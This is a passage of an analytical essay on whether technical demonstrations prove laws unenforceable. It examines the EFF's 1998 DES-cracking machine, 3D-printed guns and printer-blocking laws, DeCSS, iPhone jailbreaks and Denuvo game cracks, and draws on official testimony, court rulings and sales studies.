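One reason was the database of keys, which would have grown with every device sold and become an attractive target for spies and thieves. Another was cost. By the 1990s a computer could often encrypt in software for almost nothing, while Clipper required a special chip. Few people outside the government trusted the scheme, since the NSA had designed the cipher in secret and federal agencies would hold the keys. Blaze thought the cost would have put buyers off even if the government had solved the other problems.

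This is one participant's view, and nobody can know what would have happened with a 64-bit checksum. But Blaze had an incentive to exaggerate the effect of his own discovery, and he played it down instead. His explanation also fits the sales record better than the flaw does. Because of the delay, the flaw had little effect on phone calls, and a phone was the only product AT&T had on the market.

### What officials told Congress about DES

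After Clipper, the government promoted key recovery, under which private companies could hold the spare keys. Officials argued that the police needed this because they could not break modern encryption by brute force (trying every possible key). They usually discussed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher with a 56-bit key that had been a federal standard since 1977. By late 1997, DES was in 466 American products and 281 foreign ones.

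In March 1997, soon after a Berkeley student used 250 workstations to break a 40-bit key, NSA deputy director William Crowell told a House subcommittee that the same workstations would need an estimated 41 years on average to find a 56-bit key (Crowell 1997, *Prepared Statement of William P. Crowell, Deputy Director, National Security Agency*).

Volunteers on the internet then broke a DES message in a contest run by the company RSA. Crowell told a closed House hearing on 26 June that this had taken 78,000 computers 96 days. Louis Freeh, the director of the FBI, said at the same hearing that the bureau had neither the technology nor the "brute force capability" to read such messages, and that a four-month effort would be no use in a kidnapping. The following March, Litt (1998), a senior Justice Department official, repeated the argument to the Senate in *Testimony of Robert S. Litt*. He put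 the effort at 14,000 Pentium-class computers for more than four months and said that the FBI obviously did not have such resources.

Crowell was wrong when he told the June hearing that the volunteers would have needed 7,000 years to crack a 64-bit key. Such a key has eight more bits than a DES key, which multiplies the work by 2^8, or 256, and 256 times the volunteers' 96 days is about 67 years. His March statement gave the 7,000-year figure for the 250 workstations, so he seems to have mistakenly applied it to a network about a hundred times as fast.

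The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group in San Francisco, had a more basic objection. *Overview*, the opening chapter of its book about the project, points out that all the official estimates assumed ordinary computers. DES runs much faster on a chip designed for it than as software. In 1993 the cryptographer Michael Wiener had published a detailed design for a machine that would cost about $1 million and find a DES key in three and a half hours on average. Nobody outside government was known to have built one, and companies went on using DES.

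### The machine

EFF built its own machine, in which an ordinary personal computer controlled about 1,500 custom chips. Each chip contained 24 small circuits, and each circuit could try 2.5 million keys a second. Some of the circuit boards sat in recycled computer cases. The budget was about $210,000, of which $80,000 paid for design and testing and the rest for parts. Fewer than ten people worked on the project, all part-time, over about 18 months, and volunteers wrote the control software.

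At 9 a.m. on Monday 13 July 1998 the team started the machine on a new RSA contest message. It found the key just after 5 p.m. on Wednesday, 56 hours later. The decrypted message was "It's time for those 128-, 192-, and 256-bit keys." According to EFF's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) About the Electronic Frontier Foundation's "DES Cracker" Machine*, the final cost was well under $250,000 and the machine had tried 17,902,806,669,197,312 keys, an average of 88.8 billion a second.

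A 56-bit key has 2^56 possible values, or about 7.2 × 10^16. The share that the machine had searched was therefore

(1.79 × 10^16) ÷ (7.2 × 10^16) ≈ 0.248

or almost exactly a quarter. The team had been a little lucky, since on average a search has to cover half the keys. A full search at the same speed would take

(7.2 × 10^16) ÷ (88.8 × 10^9 per second) ≈ 811,000 seconds ≈ 9.4 days

and the average search half of that, or 4.7 days. At this speed, a full search for a 40-bit export key takes about 12 seconds. (EFF's chips handled only DES, so other 40-bit ciphers would have needed a similar machine with different chips.)

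The table compares average search times for the workstations in Crowell's statement and for EFF's machine.

| Key length | 250 workstations | DES cracker's speed |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 5.5 hours | 6 seconds |
| 56 bits | 41 years | 4.7 days |
| 64 bits | 11,000 years | 3.3 years |
| 80 bits | 690 million years | 216,000 years |
| 128 bits | about 2 × 10^23 years | about 6 × 10^19 years |

The machine was about 3,200 times as fast as the workstations. That speed made it practical to search for a 56-bit key, but searching for a 128-bit key was still impractical.

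Some officials were unconvinced. *Crypto's Key Man* (Briney, 1998) is a trade magazine interview with William Reinsch, the Commerce Department official who defended the export policy. A mailing-list member who circulated it reported the argument that EFF's success did not prove the FBI could break DES, because EFF had known the message was in English.

The objection is technically fair, since a machine that tries every key needs some way to recognise the right one, but EFF had designed for this. Decrypting with a wrong key produces what look like random characters, and only about 69 of the 256 possible characters are letters, digits, spaces or common punctuation. The chance that a wrong key yields eight acceptable characters in a row is roughly (1/4)^8, or 1 in 65,536. The chips then applied the same test to a second group of eight. The two tests left about 17 million candidate keys out of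 72 quadrillion, few enough for ordinary software to check. EFF also reported that the machine had recovered keys for Word and Excel files when the team knew only which program had made them.

### What one search could settle

A single run of this machine is much better evidence than most staged demonstrations. The machine tries every possible key, so it will find any DES key within 9.4 days if it can recognise the message. Luck affects only how early the key turns up, so there is no need to worry that the success was picked from many unreported failures. EFF was also far poorer than the FBI, the NSA and most foreign governments, so they could afford such a machine too. EFF published the full design, which let other engineers check the result and copy the machine.

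The result showed that breaking DES took no more than $250,000 and nine and a half days. This refuted the suggestion that breaking one message took thousands of computers and several months. Specialists had expected as much. The programming magazine Dr. Dobb's remarked that predictions from as far back as the 1970s about the falling cost of such a machine had proved accurate, and that the real news was how long the government had denied it was possible.

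The earlier internet contests had already shown that people could break DES, but they needed thousands of volunteers who all knew about the attempt, while a machine in one room could do it secretly. Whitfield Diffie, one of the inventors of public-key cryptography, observed in EFF's press release that nobody could use a network of volunteers against a real secret message, because the effort would be impossible to hide.

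EFF also wrote that the officials had been "either lying or incompetent", which the machine could not prove. EFF conceded that some of the testimony may have been literally true. The volunteers had needed months, and the FBI may have owned nothing better. But the testimony misleadingly implied that the FBI could not have got anything better at a reasonable price.

NIST had begun work on a successor to DES before the machine existed, but it moved quickly afterward. In February 1999, NIST (1999) cited the $250,000 machine and said that it could "no longer support the use of the DES for many applications". It proposed Triple DES, which applies the cipher three times, and a notice in the Federal Register (1999) that November gave the recent key searches as the reason. The government withdrew the DES standard in 2005, according to NIST (2016). Wiener's paper design had produced no comparable response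 in five years. A banking industry representative told the Associated Press, in CBS News' *Secret Code Quickly Cracked*, that the result was not devastating but that chief executives were calling their security officers about it.

### The policy question that remained

The officials' case for key recovery rested on more than how long DES took to break. Litt had also argued that lengthening a key is far easier than building a faster computer, and that 128-bit encryption was already becoming common. The bottom row of the table supports him. EFF's success even strengthened this argument, because it gave people a reason to abandon the one popular cipher that the police could hope to break.

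The machine was also too slow to help in a kidnapping case. It took nearly five days on average to find a key, so one machine running all year would find about 78. EFF estimated that 200 times as much hardware could find a key in about half an hour and would cost at most $40 million, probably much less with a fresh design. Freeh's objection therefore held for the machine that EFF built, but it was much weaker for one that the federal government could have bought.

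The officials also did not claim that key recovery would be airtight. Freeh (1997), in *Statement of Louis J. Freeh*, rejected the argument that the encryption "genie is out of the bottle" and said that nobody expected the policy to stop every criminal from using other products. He wanted recoverable encryption to become the norm, so that most people would use it without thinking. He was claiming that the policy could be enforced to a degree, and the time needed to break DES has almost no bearing on that claim.

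To judge the policy, Congress needed to know how often encryption prevented the police from getting evidence, and how much a system of spare keys would cost everyone else and weaken their security. Freeh said encryption had frustrated 12 of the FBI's court-approved wiretaps and similar intercepts in 1996, up from 5 the year before. EFF cited a 1997 study in which Dorothy Denning and William Baugh found no case of a suspect going free because the police could not read encrypted files. Denning had publicly supported Clipper, so she had little obvious reason to play the problem down.

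Later figures also suggest that the officials' fears were exaggerated, at least for the following decade. The government gave up on key recovery and relaxed the export rules around 2000. Blaze reports that in 2010 police met encryption in 6 of 3,194 wiretaps, and that it never stopped them from getting the evidence. He thought investigators had adapted, mainly by getting messages or keys from the computers at either end. The count leaves out any wiretaps that investigators never requested because they expected to hear only noise.

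## The Liberator pistol and printed firearms

The Liberator, the best-known staged demonstration of the 2010s, is harder to judge than the release of PGP because its organisers could count only downloads. Anyone abroad who installed a copy of PGP had working encryption, but someone who downloads the file for a printed gun still has to find a printer, make the parts and trust the result enough to fire it, and many people will stop before that point.

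Cody Wilson, a law student in Texas, led a group called Defense Distributed. In early May 2013 he fired the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol that the group had 3D-printed almost entirely. The group posted the files online and told Forbes that people had downloaded them about 100,000 times in two days. The State Department then ordered Wilson to take the files down. It treated posting a gun design online as a way of distributing weapons abroad (Martinez, 2018, *Why the Legal Battle Over 3D-Printed Guns May Prove Futile*). Wilson obeyed, but other sites already had copies.

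Everytown's *Printing Violence* (2025) quotes Wilson as saying that the technology "will break gun control". Everytown, which campaigns for stricter gun laws, describes the pistol as part of a project to stop governments from enforcing laws at all.

American gun law placed few restrictions on what Wilson did. Federal law let most adults make a gun for their own use without a serial number, and Wilson had a manufacturer's licence anyway. A 1988 statute banned guns that security equipment cannot detect. Other federal controls applied mainly at the point of sale, where licensed dealers had to check buyers and record serial numbers. The Liberator offered a way to get a gun without a dealer, but the government acted against Wilson under the export law it had earlier used against encryption code.

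### Reporters and police print their own

Journalists soon used the pistol to test a different control, security screening. In May 2013 two reporters from the Mail on Sunday, a British newspaper, carried a printed Liberator through the checks at a London station and onto a train to Paris. In June a crew from Israel's Channel 10 took one into the Israeli parliament and got close to the prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. They had left out the barrel and the ammunition, so it could not fire. Both stunts confirmed that metal detectors are bad at finding plastic, which security staff presumably knew, but did not measure how often guards would miss a complete, loaded weapon.

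Police in New South Wales, Australia, printed two of the guns that May to find out whether they worked. One fired a bullet with enough force to kill, and the other burst. When the US Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) tested the gun later that year, some copies shattered and one fired eight shots.

Two guns are too few to estimate reliability precisely. With one failure, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true failure rate runs from about 1 percent to 99 percent. The police tests did establish that the pistol could kill its target and that it could injure whoever was holding it. Everytown, which has reason to stress the danger of printed guns, calls the Liberator "more of a theoretical threat than a practical one" because it broke after a few shots.

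### Eleven years of litigation

Wilson sued the State Department in 2015, arguing that its order violated his right to free speech. In June 2018 the department unexpectedly settled and agreed to let him publish the files. Several states sued to stop the release, and on 31 July, the night before the planned date, Judge Robert Lasnik temporarily blocked the settlement. Wilson shut down his website. His lawyer told Martinez that the files had already been up for several days and that people had downloaded them thousands of times.

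New Jersey's attorney general threatened the company with legal action that July, and in November the state made it a crime to print a gun without a manufacturer's licence, or to send printable gun files to anyone in New Jersey who lacks one. According to *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (Krause, 2026), the company responded by taking the files offline and mailing them to customers on memory sticks. It resumed online distribution in 2020, but it now screens visitors and turns away anyone outside the United States and anyone in New Jersey without a federal firearms licence.

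New Jersey did change the behaviour of Defense Distributed, which had set out to show that such laws are pointless. A company with a name, an address and a lawyer is easy to regulate, as Kerr observed of businesses in general. But New Jersey residents whom the company turns away can find similar files elsewhere in minutes, so this probably has very little effect on who has the files.

In February 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the company's case against New Jersey. An appeals court had earlier held, in Junger's case, that the constitution protects source code. Krause, who wrote the 2026 decision, accepted that the constitution protects some code, but not "purely functional code" that nobody uses or intends to use to express anything. The company had not given the court enough facts to decide which kind its files were, and had turned down a chance to add them. According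 to *Is Code Protected Speech?*, the decision sets out a new five-factor test to tell the two kinds apart.

The plaintiffs also claimed that the New Jersey law violated their right to bear arms. The trial judge dismissed the claim because they had not alleged that the law had stopped anyone from printing a gun, or that anyone had tried and failed.

Defense Distributed has petitioned the Supreme Court, arguing that the appeals courts disagree about when code counts as speech (Defense Distributed, 2026). The company filed its petition on 10 August. New Jersey waived its right to reply, but the Court asked for a reply, and the state filed one on 25 November (U.S. Supreme Court, *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport*, 2026). The Court has not yet decided whether to hear the case.

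### Copies, working guns and futile laws

Wilson's slogan combines three claims, and the evidence for them differs a good deal.

It is well established that nobody can recall the files. The law professor Eugene Volokh told Martinez in 2018 that even a complete victory over Defense Distributed would leave the foreign sites untouched. To block those, he thought, the government would need a national list of forbidden websites, "the way China does things". In a 2023 study that Everytown cites, researchers found more than 1,000 different designs at 2,100 places online. As a milder option, Volokh suggested that Google could remove sites with gun files from its search results, as it had done with sellers of unregulated medicines at the request of US drug regulators. That would make the files harder to find without removing them.

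The second claim is that a person can print a usable gun. In 2013 this was barely true, if "usable" means something that a criminal would choose over an ordinary pistol. It is true now, after years of hobbyists testing and improving each other's designs. Everytown reports printed semi-automatic weapons comparable to factory-made ones, and police say that the gun that killed Brian Thompson, the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare, in December 2024 was probably printed. The Liberator was a bad gun, but people who dismissed it for that reason in 2013 did not foresee how much printed guns would improve.

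Both the printers and a gap in American law contributed to this progress. The most common printed guns in the United States rely on factory-made components that people can lawfully buy without a background check.

The third claim, that gun law is futile, does not follow from the other two. It depends on how many people make guns this way, who they are, and whether they would otherwise have gone without a gun.

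### From downloads to crimes

Nobody knows how many of the first 100,000 downloads led to a printed pistol. Some of the downloaders were surely reporters, police officers, collectors or people who were just curious.

The Justice Department's count of privately made guns gives a crude upper limit on the Liberator's use in crime for a single year. These guns, often called "ghost guns", are made outside a licensed factory and have no serial number. In 2017, four years after the release, police across the country recovered about 1,600 of them in crimes and submitted them to federal authorities for tracing (finding out who first bought a gun). Even if all of them had been Liberators, which they certainly were not, that would be 1.6 guns for every 100 downloads in the first two days.

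The number of privately made guns that police asked ATF to trace then rose to nearly 27,500 in 2023, according to ABC News' *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (2026). That is about 17 times the 2017 figure, and roughly 4 or 5 percent of the more than 600,000 trace requests police were by then sending ATF each year. Part of the increase is probably due to more reporting, since a gun with no serial number is almost impossible to trace and police once had little reason to submit one.

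The count does not separate printed guns from the rest, most of which apparently came from parts kits, sets of nearly finished components that buyers completed at home. Everytown has collected data from twenty cities that do count printed guns separately. The lawmaker behind California's printer bill cited these data when she announced it in *Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan and Everytown for Gun Safety Announce Legislation* (2026). According to press reports from 2025, police in those cities recovered a little over 30 printed guns in 2020 and about 325 in 2024.

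That is a tenfold rise in four years, but it averages only about 16 guns per city. Police may mistake some printed guns for kit guns, and the twenty cities are not a random sample. Even so, the undercount would have to be very large for printing to have been a major source of American crime guns in 2024.

The likely reason is that criminals have easier ways to get a gun. The California governor's office says in *Newsom Signs 10-Bill Gun Safety Package, Citing State's No. 1 Ranking* (2026) that 42 percent of the guns police recovered and traced in the state in 2025 came from dealers in other states. A printed pistol does little to undermine a law that people can already get around by driving to Nevada for a gun. Officials made a similar argument for the Clipper chip when they said criminals would use simpler alternatives to Blaze's trick.

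### What happened when the kits became harder to buy

The parts kits are a better test of enforceability than the Liberator because the government changed the rule and the effects are partly measurable. In 2022 ATF decided that many kits counted as firearms, so companies selling them would need a licence and would have to add serial numbers and run background checks on customers. Manufacturers and gun owners challenged the rule, but the Supreme Court upheld it in March 2025. By then Polymer80, once the largest producer of the kits, had reportedly dissolved, as Smoking Gun's *Glock named top manufacturer of crime guns in California* notes.

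California publishes the most useful figures. Police there recovered 59,544 crime guns of all kinds in 2021 and 56,245 in 2024, a fall of 3,299. Recoveries of ghost guns fell by 31 percent over the same period, and Smoking Gun, a site critical of the gun industry, attributes most of the overall fall to them. If they accounted for all of it, the 2021 number would have been

3,299 ÷ 0.31 ≈ 10,600

and the 2024 number about 7,300, or 13 percent of that year's crime guns. Recoveries of every other kind of gun would have stayed level. That comparison matters, because a general decline in crime or in police work should have reduced both groups.

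The governor's office reports that recoveries fell by a further 17 percent in 2025 and by 37 percent in total since 2021. The earlier 31 percent drop followed by a 17 percent drop would total 43 percent, so the state may have revised its counts. Either way, recoveries fell by more than a third in four years.

California also passed its own laws in 2022 and 2023, and the state and its cities sued manufacturers. *Gun Violence Data and Research*, from the California Attorney General's Office, attributes the progress to the combination of these measures and the federal rule. The national count kept rising after the rule took effect in August 2022, though more slowly, from about 25,800 in 2022 to nearly 27,500 in 2023. A quick national fall was unlikely because many of the kits that companies had already sold were still in circulation.

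Everytown says that people who could no longer buy kits started printing guns instead, and the figures from the twenty cities are consistent with this. But the switch has been far from complete in California, where the official total for ghost guns includes printed ones and still fell. If controls on homemade guns were futile, printed guns should have made up the loss, but they had not done so by 2025.

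### Where ordinary guns are scarce

A printed gun is more useful to a criminal in a country where other guns are hard to get. Japan allows almost no private handguns. In 2014, police there arrested Yoshitomo Imura, a college employee who had made several printed pistols and shown them off in online videos. Police found that at least two of the pistols could fire live rounds, but they found no ammunition. A court sentenced him to two years in prison, and the judge accused him of trying to make the country's gun controls ineffective.

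Shootings in Japan have killed only a handful of people in a typical year since 2013. One of them was the former prime minister Shinzo Abe, shot in July 2022 by a man who had made the gun himself without a 3D printer. A determined person could therefore defeat one of the world's strictest gun laws, but very few others have. Judging by Japan, printers also added less than Wilson supposed, since people could make crude guns long before 2013.

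In October 2019, a man attacked a synagogue in Halle, Germany, with homemade guns, some of which had printed parts. He had written that he wanted to prove improvised weapons were viable. The guns jammed repeatedly and he never got into the synagogue, but he killed two people nearby. He would probably have killed more with factory-made weapons.

Everytown warns that newer designs need no components that any country regulates and so threaten the laws that have kept European gun violence low. This is a serious concern, and the Japanese and German cases cannot settle it because they predate some of the better designs. Better evidence would be the number of printed guns that European police recover each year, compared with the number of other illegal guns.

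### Printers that refuse to print guns

New York and California had focused on the files and the people who print them. In 2026 both states passed laws that would require new 3D printers to check each design and block the printing of gun parts. Neither requirement is yet in force.

New York's mandate for gun-blocking technology in 3D printers is part of a budget bill that became law on 27 May, according to LegiScan's *NY S09005* (2026). The printer would compare every design with a state library of gun blueprints and reject close matches. An expert panel must report first, and the state must then issue performance standards. The ban on selling printers without the technology starts a year after the standards are issued, as Consumer Rights Wiki's *New York 3D printer blocking technology mandate* explains. The ban can start no earlier than 2029, and the state can postpone it if the panel finds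 that the technology is not ready.

CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026) records that an earlier version of the California bill would have banned the sale of printers without blocking technology from 1 December 2029 and made it a crime to disable the blocking to make guns. Legislators removed both provisions. The version that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 26 September depends entirely on ASTM International, a private body that writes technical standards.

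| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Signed | 27 May 2026 | 26 September 2026 |
| What has to happen first | Expert panel reports, then the state issues standards | ASTM publishes a standard, then the state issues rules within 24 months |
| Likely start | 2029 at the earliest | Around 2029 to 2031, if ASTM acts |
| What happens if the technology is not ready | The state postpones the start | The state may stop checking for a standard after 1 July 2029 |

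Kerry Stevenson, who writes about the 3D printing industry, expects the California law never to take effect. In *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement*, Stevenson (2026) argues that software cannot reliably recognise gun parts because many have the same shapes as harmless objects. A hand drill looks somewhat like a gun, so if the software lets drills through, designers will make guns that look like drills. On this view, no workable standard can exist, so ASTM will never publish one.

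Bill Decker, who chairs the Association of 3D Printing, supports both laws but predicts that they will fail. He told ABC News that criminals would alter their designs or print them somewhere else, and that more aggressive blocking would stop more harmless print jobs. Volokh pointed out in 2018 that owners can modify the software on their printers. The laws also do not cover existing printers, and Decker estimates that there are more than 3 million worldwide.

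A made-up example shows why false blocking could be a serious problem even with accurate software. Suppose people in a state print a million objects a week, of which 100 are gun parts. The software catches 90 percent of the gun parts and wrongly blocks one innocent object in 1,000. It stops 90 gun parts and about 1,000 innocent objects, so roughly 92 percent of the blocked jobs are mistakes. To reduce mistakes to half of the blocked jobs, the software could wrongly block only about one innocent object in 11,000.

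Supporters reply that the technology already exists. "Geometric search is mature", Julian Chultarsky of Physna told ABC News, although Physna makes this kind of software and would gain from a mandate. Supporters also never promised perfection. According to California Assembly's *AB 2047* (2026), an analysis of the May version of the bill, the state would have set acceptable error rates and would not have required the software to catch everything. Many photocopiers already block the copying of banknotes, but this precedent is only partly encouraging, because central banks print special patterns on their notes to help machines recognise them and gun designers will not do the same for their designs.

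The laws have little chance of stopping the hobbyists who design these guns, since people who can develop a new weapon can also alter a printer or build one. A teenager with a $250 printer and a downloaded file is a more realistic target. Everytown stresses that printers have become cheap and simple enough for beginners, who are the least able to get round a block. An experienced designer could still help them by publishing an altered file that the software fails to recognise, and the states would then have to keep updating their libraries, as antivirus companies do.

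Somebody will almost certainly defeat the first approved printer on camera, perhaps within days of its going on sale. The video would be almost worthless as evidence about teenagers unless it came with a file or program they could use. The number of printed guns that police recover would be much more informative, and the states could start collecting it now to establish a baseline, several years before the requirement takes effect.

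## Cracked DVDs, unlocked phones and pirated games

A printer's block on making gun parts has to work even when the owner tries to get around it, and film studios and game publishers have faced the same problem for decades. Copy protection, also called digital rights management (DRM), scrambles a film or game, or ties it to one device, so that only approved equipment can open it. But that equipment has to contain the key, and millions of people have the equipment at home.

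Copyright owners knew that such locks would sometimes fail, so they pressed for laws to back them up. In the United States, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 made it illegal to break a lock that controls access to a copyrighted work, or to distribute tools for doing so.

### DeCSS as a poem, a shirt and a prime number

In October 1999 Jon Lech Johansen, a 15-year-old Norwegian, and two people who remain anonymous released DeCSS, a program that unscrambled DVDs. The discs' encryption, the Content Scramble System (CSS), used 40-bit keys, the same length as export-grade encryption, and flaws in the cipher made it even weaker. Supporters of DeCSS said people needed it to watch their own discs on Linux, a free operating system that had no licensed DVD player. DeCSS also made films much easier to copy.

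The staged demonstrations began when the film studios and the DVD Copy Control Association, which licenses CSS, went to court to get the program off the internet. A company called Copyleft sold a T-shirt with the code on it, and the association added Copyleft to its lawsuit. In 2001 the programmer Seth Schoen wrote a poem of 465 haiku that explained the method and argued that code is speech.

The same year, Phil Carmody searched for and found a prime number that encoded a compressed copy of a DVD-descrambling program. Any computer file is a string of ones and zeros, so it can be read as one very large number. Mathematicians keep public lists of notable primes, so there was a reason to publish the number regardless of the program it encoded.

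These versions were a fair objection to the ban. A court that outlaws a program must either outlaw an exact description of it too or explain the difference, much as the State Department had to explain why it controlled Karn's disk and not his book. But the versions are little evidence about whether the ban could be enforced, because nobody who wanted to copy a film would have started from a poem when the program itself was still on plenty of websites.

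### What the courts decided

The film studios sued Eric Corley, who published a hacker magazine and had posted DeCSS on its website. When Judge Lewis Kaplan ordered him to remove it, he linked to other sites that had it. In August 2000 Kaplan banned the links too.

Corley's side had argued that an order would be futile because copies were everywhere. Kaplan replied that a man who is about to set fire to a pasture cannot defend himself by pointing out that a wildfire is already heading for it. A federal appeals court upheld the order in November 2001. It accepted that computer code is speech, but held that the government could regulate what the code does.

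In California, the DVD association claimed that DeCSS revealed a trade secret. In February 2004 an appeals court found too little evidence that CSS had still been a secret when the trial court issued its order, because people had already spread the code so widely. Reposting the code helped to defeat this claim, which depended on secrecy, but it was no defence under the DMCA, which bans such tools however common they are. In Norway, the courts acquitted Johansen in 2003.

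The American ban worked best against companies. A week before the California decision, a federal court stopped 321 Studios from selling its DVD-copying programs, and the firm closed that summer. In 2009, ten years after DeCSS, another judge blocked RealNetworks from selling software that saved DVDs to a hard disk. Free copying programs remained easy to find throughout, but shoppers could not buy a DVD player with a copy button, and anyone who wanted to copy discs had to look for a tool to do it.

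### The Darknet argument

In 2002 four Microsoft engineers explained why copy protection on a film or song might be useless even if most people could not break it. In their paper *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, Biddle, England and colleagues used "darknet" to mean all the ways people share digital content, from file-sharing networks to copied discs and borrowed passwords.

The engineers assumed that some buyers of any widely sold work will be able to get it into a form they can copy, that people will copy things that interest them if they can, and that fast connections link these people. If so, only one person needs the skill to break the lock, because everyone else can download the result. A better lock hinders only that person. It may even help the pirates, since paying customers have to put up with a lock that the pirated copy doesn't have. The engineers advised sellers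 to compete with the darknet on price and convenience.

They also considered attacks on the sharing networks. According to *Microsoft examines the Darknet*, a report from the time, they concluded that such attacks would probably be ineffective, even though most networks had weak points such as a central index. A court order had shut down the music-sharing service Napster in 2001, and its users had moved to other networks.

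This is the fullest statement of "break once, break everywhere", and it holds only under three conditions. The copies must be as good as the original, which is true of a film file but was not of a printed Liberator. Distribution must be cheap and hard to stop. The owner of the lock must also be unable to repair it afterwards. A company can patch a jailbroken chatbot on its own servers, but it cannot recall copied model weights.

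DVDs met all three conditions. The studios could not change the copy protection on discs they had already sold, and a stronger system would not have worked in the players people owned. The designers of the next format, high-definition discs, tried to fix this by making it possible to cancel a compromised key on future releases. In 2007 somebody published one of the keys, and thousands of people reposted it in protest when lawyers demanded its removal. The licensing body replaced the key, but hackers had found the new one by the end of May, about when the first discs to use it reached shops, so the replacement did little good.

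### iPhones and the effect of patches

Apple's repairs did last. A jailbreak, in the original sense, removes the restrictions that stop an iPhone from running software Apple has not approved. (Unlocking a phone for use on another company's network is a separate matter.) Jailbreakers published free tools that anyone could run, so the first two conditions of the Darknet argument were largely met. But each tool relied on flaws in particular versions of iOS, the phone's operating system, and Apple could fix those flaws in a new version.

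In February 2013 a tool called evasi0n was used on nearly seven million devices in four days, and Apple patched the flaws six weeks later. In May 2020 another public tool worked on the newest version of iOS, and Apple released a patch in only nine days.

The tools also took longer to arrive. The first public jailbreak for iOS 9 came about four weeks after Apple released it in September 2015. Owners of recent iPhones waited about 15 months for one that worked on iOS 15, which came out in September 2021, and about 17 months for iOS 16. At the end of 2024, iPhones running iOS 17 still had no public jailbreak, more than a year after its release.

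In September 2019, a researcher published a flaw in iPhone memory that Apple could not rewrite, so no update could remove it from phones already sold. It affected models up to the iPhone X of 2017. Apple had already fixed the flaw in newer phones, and iOS 17 does not run on any of the affected ones. People got rid of the flaw by replacing their phones, which took years.

The law does not explain this decline, because jailbreaks became rarer even though American owners had less to fear from the law after 2010. The DMCA lets the Librarian of Congress grant exemptions every three years, and in July 2010, over Apple's objections, the Librarian allowed people to jailbreak their phones to run lawfully obtained software. Later rounds renewed the exemption, and the 2015 round extended it to tablets. The exemption covers jailbreaking itself but not distributing the tools.

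Better engineering is probably the main reason, but two others make its effect harder to judge. Apple gradually added many of the features that people used to jailbreak their phones to get, so demand fell. Flaws also became valuable. In 2015 a broker offered a million dollars for a way to break into iOS 9 remotely, which is a strong reason not to give one away.

A count of public jailbreaks understates how many people can break into an iPhone. In 2021 researchers found Pegasus, spyware that an Israeli company sells to governments, on fully updated iPhones. Apple's lock now stops most owners from installing unapproved software, but some governments can still buy a way past it.

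### Denuvo and the first twelve weeks

Denuvo, an Austrian company, sells protection for PC games, and pirates have been cracking it since shortly after its launch in 2014. Kaczmarek (2019) wrote that hackers "invariably" break DRM, and asked why anyone bothers with it. Denuvo's sales director answered that the protection only has to work for a few weeks, because it is meant to protect a game's early sales.

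The economist William Volckmann tested that claim in *Revenue effects of Denuvo digital rights management on PC video games*, using 86 protected games released on Steam, the largest online shop for PC games, between September 2014 and the end of 2022. Publishers rarely disclose sales, so he estimated them from the number of new user reviews and, for single-player games, the average number of people playing, according to KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release*. He then compared games cracked at different times and found that a game lost about 19 percent of its revenue in each week after a crack became available.

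The total loss therefore depends on how much of the game's revenue was still to come when it was cracked. The table's figures for early cracks and for cracks after six weeks come from Slashdot's summary, *The True Cost of Game Piracy*, and the twelve-week figure comes from Volckmann. The last column is each loss divided by the loss for a crack at launch.

| When the crack appears | Loss of total revenue | Share of revenue still to come |
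|---|---|---|
| First week | about 20% | nearly all |
| After six weeks | about 5% | about a quarter |
| After twelve weeks or more | close to zero | very little |

Volckmann estimated that Denuvo protected 15 percent of total revenue on average, with a median of 20 percent. The median is higher because the typical game in the sample went uncracked for more than twelve weeks and kept the full 20 percent. According to Mein-MMO's *„20 Percent*, three-quarters of the games were still uncracked after about seven weeks and half after five months. If the quarter cracked early lost 12 percent each, a rough midpoint, the average loss across the whole sample would be 3 percent. Without protection, all the games would have lost 20 percent, so the benefit is about 17 percent, not far from his average.

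The comparison is fair only if pirates did not crack certain kinds of game first. Volckmann found no such pattern. According to heise online's *Games*, more expensive and better-reviewed games were not cracked sooner, although with 86 games he could have missed a weak pattern. His sales figures are also estimates. The 15 percent gain does not account for what publishers pay for Denuvo or for players who refuse to buy games that have it.

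Despite those reservations, this is far better evidence than a crack, because it includes the games that pirates failed to break in time. A pirate who cracks a game after five months has defeated its copy protection but cost the publisher almost nothing. TechSpot notes that many publishers remove Denuvo themselves after some months.

### Games cracked before their release

Denuvo has become much less effective since the study. For years the company stayed ahead of pirates by replacing its locks. When an Italian group got past one version in early 2018, the next was already ready, and TechPowerUp reported that the company had even updated a game already on sale. Then in late 2025 pirates developed a new kind of bypass that worked on one game after another. By April 2026 a popular piracy forum listed every Denuvo game as cracked or bypassed, except those for virtual-reality headsets, according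 to PCGamesN's *Denuvo dealt major blow*. Pirates had bypassed one of the listed games, Pragmata, two days before it went on sale.

On Volckmann's figures, a publisher in that position would lose the full 20 percent. The true loss may have been smaller, because the bypass required users to switch off some of Windows' security features. Each user had to accept that drawback, however widely the files spread. According to VGC's *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games* (2026), some players preferred to wait for an ordinary crack. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of the losses for 2026.

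Denuvo responded with both law and engineering. On 14 September it sued an anonymous cracker known as voices38 over 26 games. It does not own the games, so it relied on the DMCA's ban on breaking digital locks. Van der Sar's *Denuvo Sues Game Cracker 'voices38' for Bypassing its Anti-Tamper DRM* reports that this was apparently Denuvo's first case against a cracker in an American court. Two weeks later the group behind the new bypasses reportedly disbanded, and a member mentioned legal action as a concern (TweakTown, *Piracy group behind hypervisor-based Denuvo bypasses disbands following Denuvo's lawsuit against voices38*, 2026).

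Star Wars: Galactic Racer came out on 6 October with a stronger version of Denuvo. Pirates had not bypassed it when PlayGround.ru's *Irdeto улучшила защиту Denuvo в Star Wars* covered the game shortly after launch, although they had cracked most of the year's releases by then. A few days is little evidence, and because the group had just disbanded, it is hard to tell whether the stronger Denuvo or the lawsuit kept the game uncracked.

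The lawsuit's only visible effect on voices38 has been to make them more careful. Van der Sar's *Denuvo Fails to Unmask Game Cracker 'voices38', Eyes Private Tracker and Crypto* reports that Discord had no identifying details left, Reddit refused to hand anything over, and the game accounts at Valve, which runs Steam, pointed to several countries. The cracker has kept releasing new work, including a crack for Atomfall in October. The game was already about 18 months old, so by Volckmann's estimate that crack did almost no damage.

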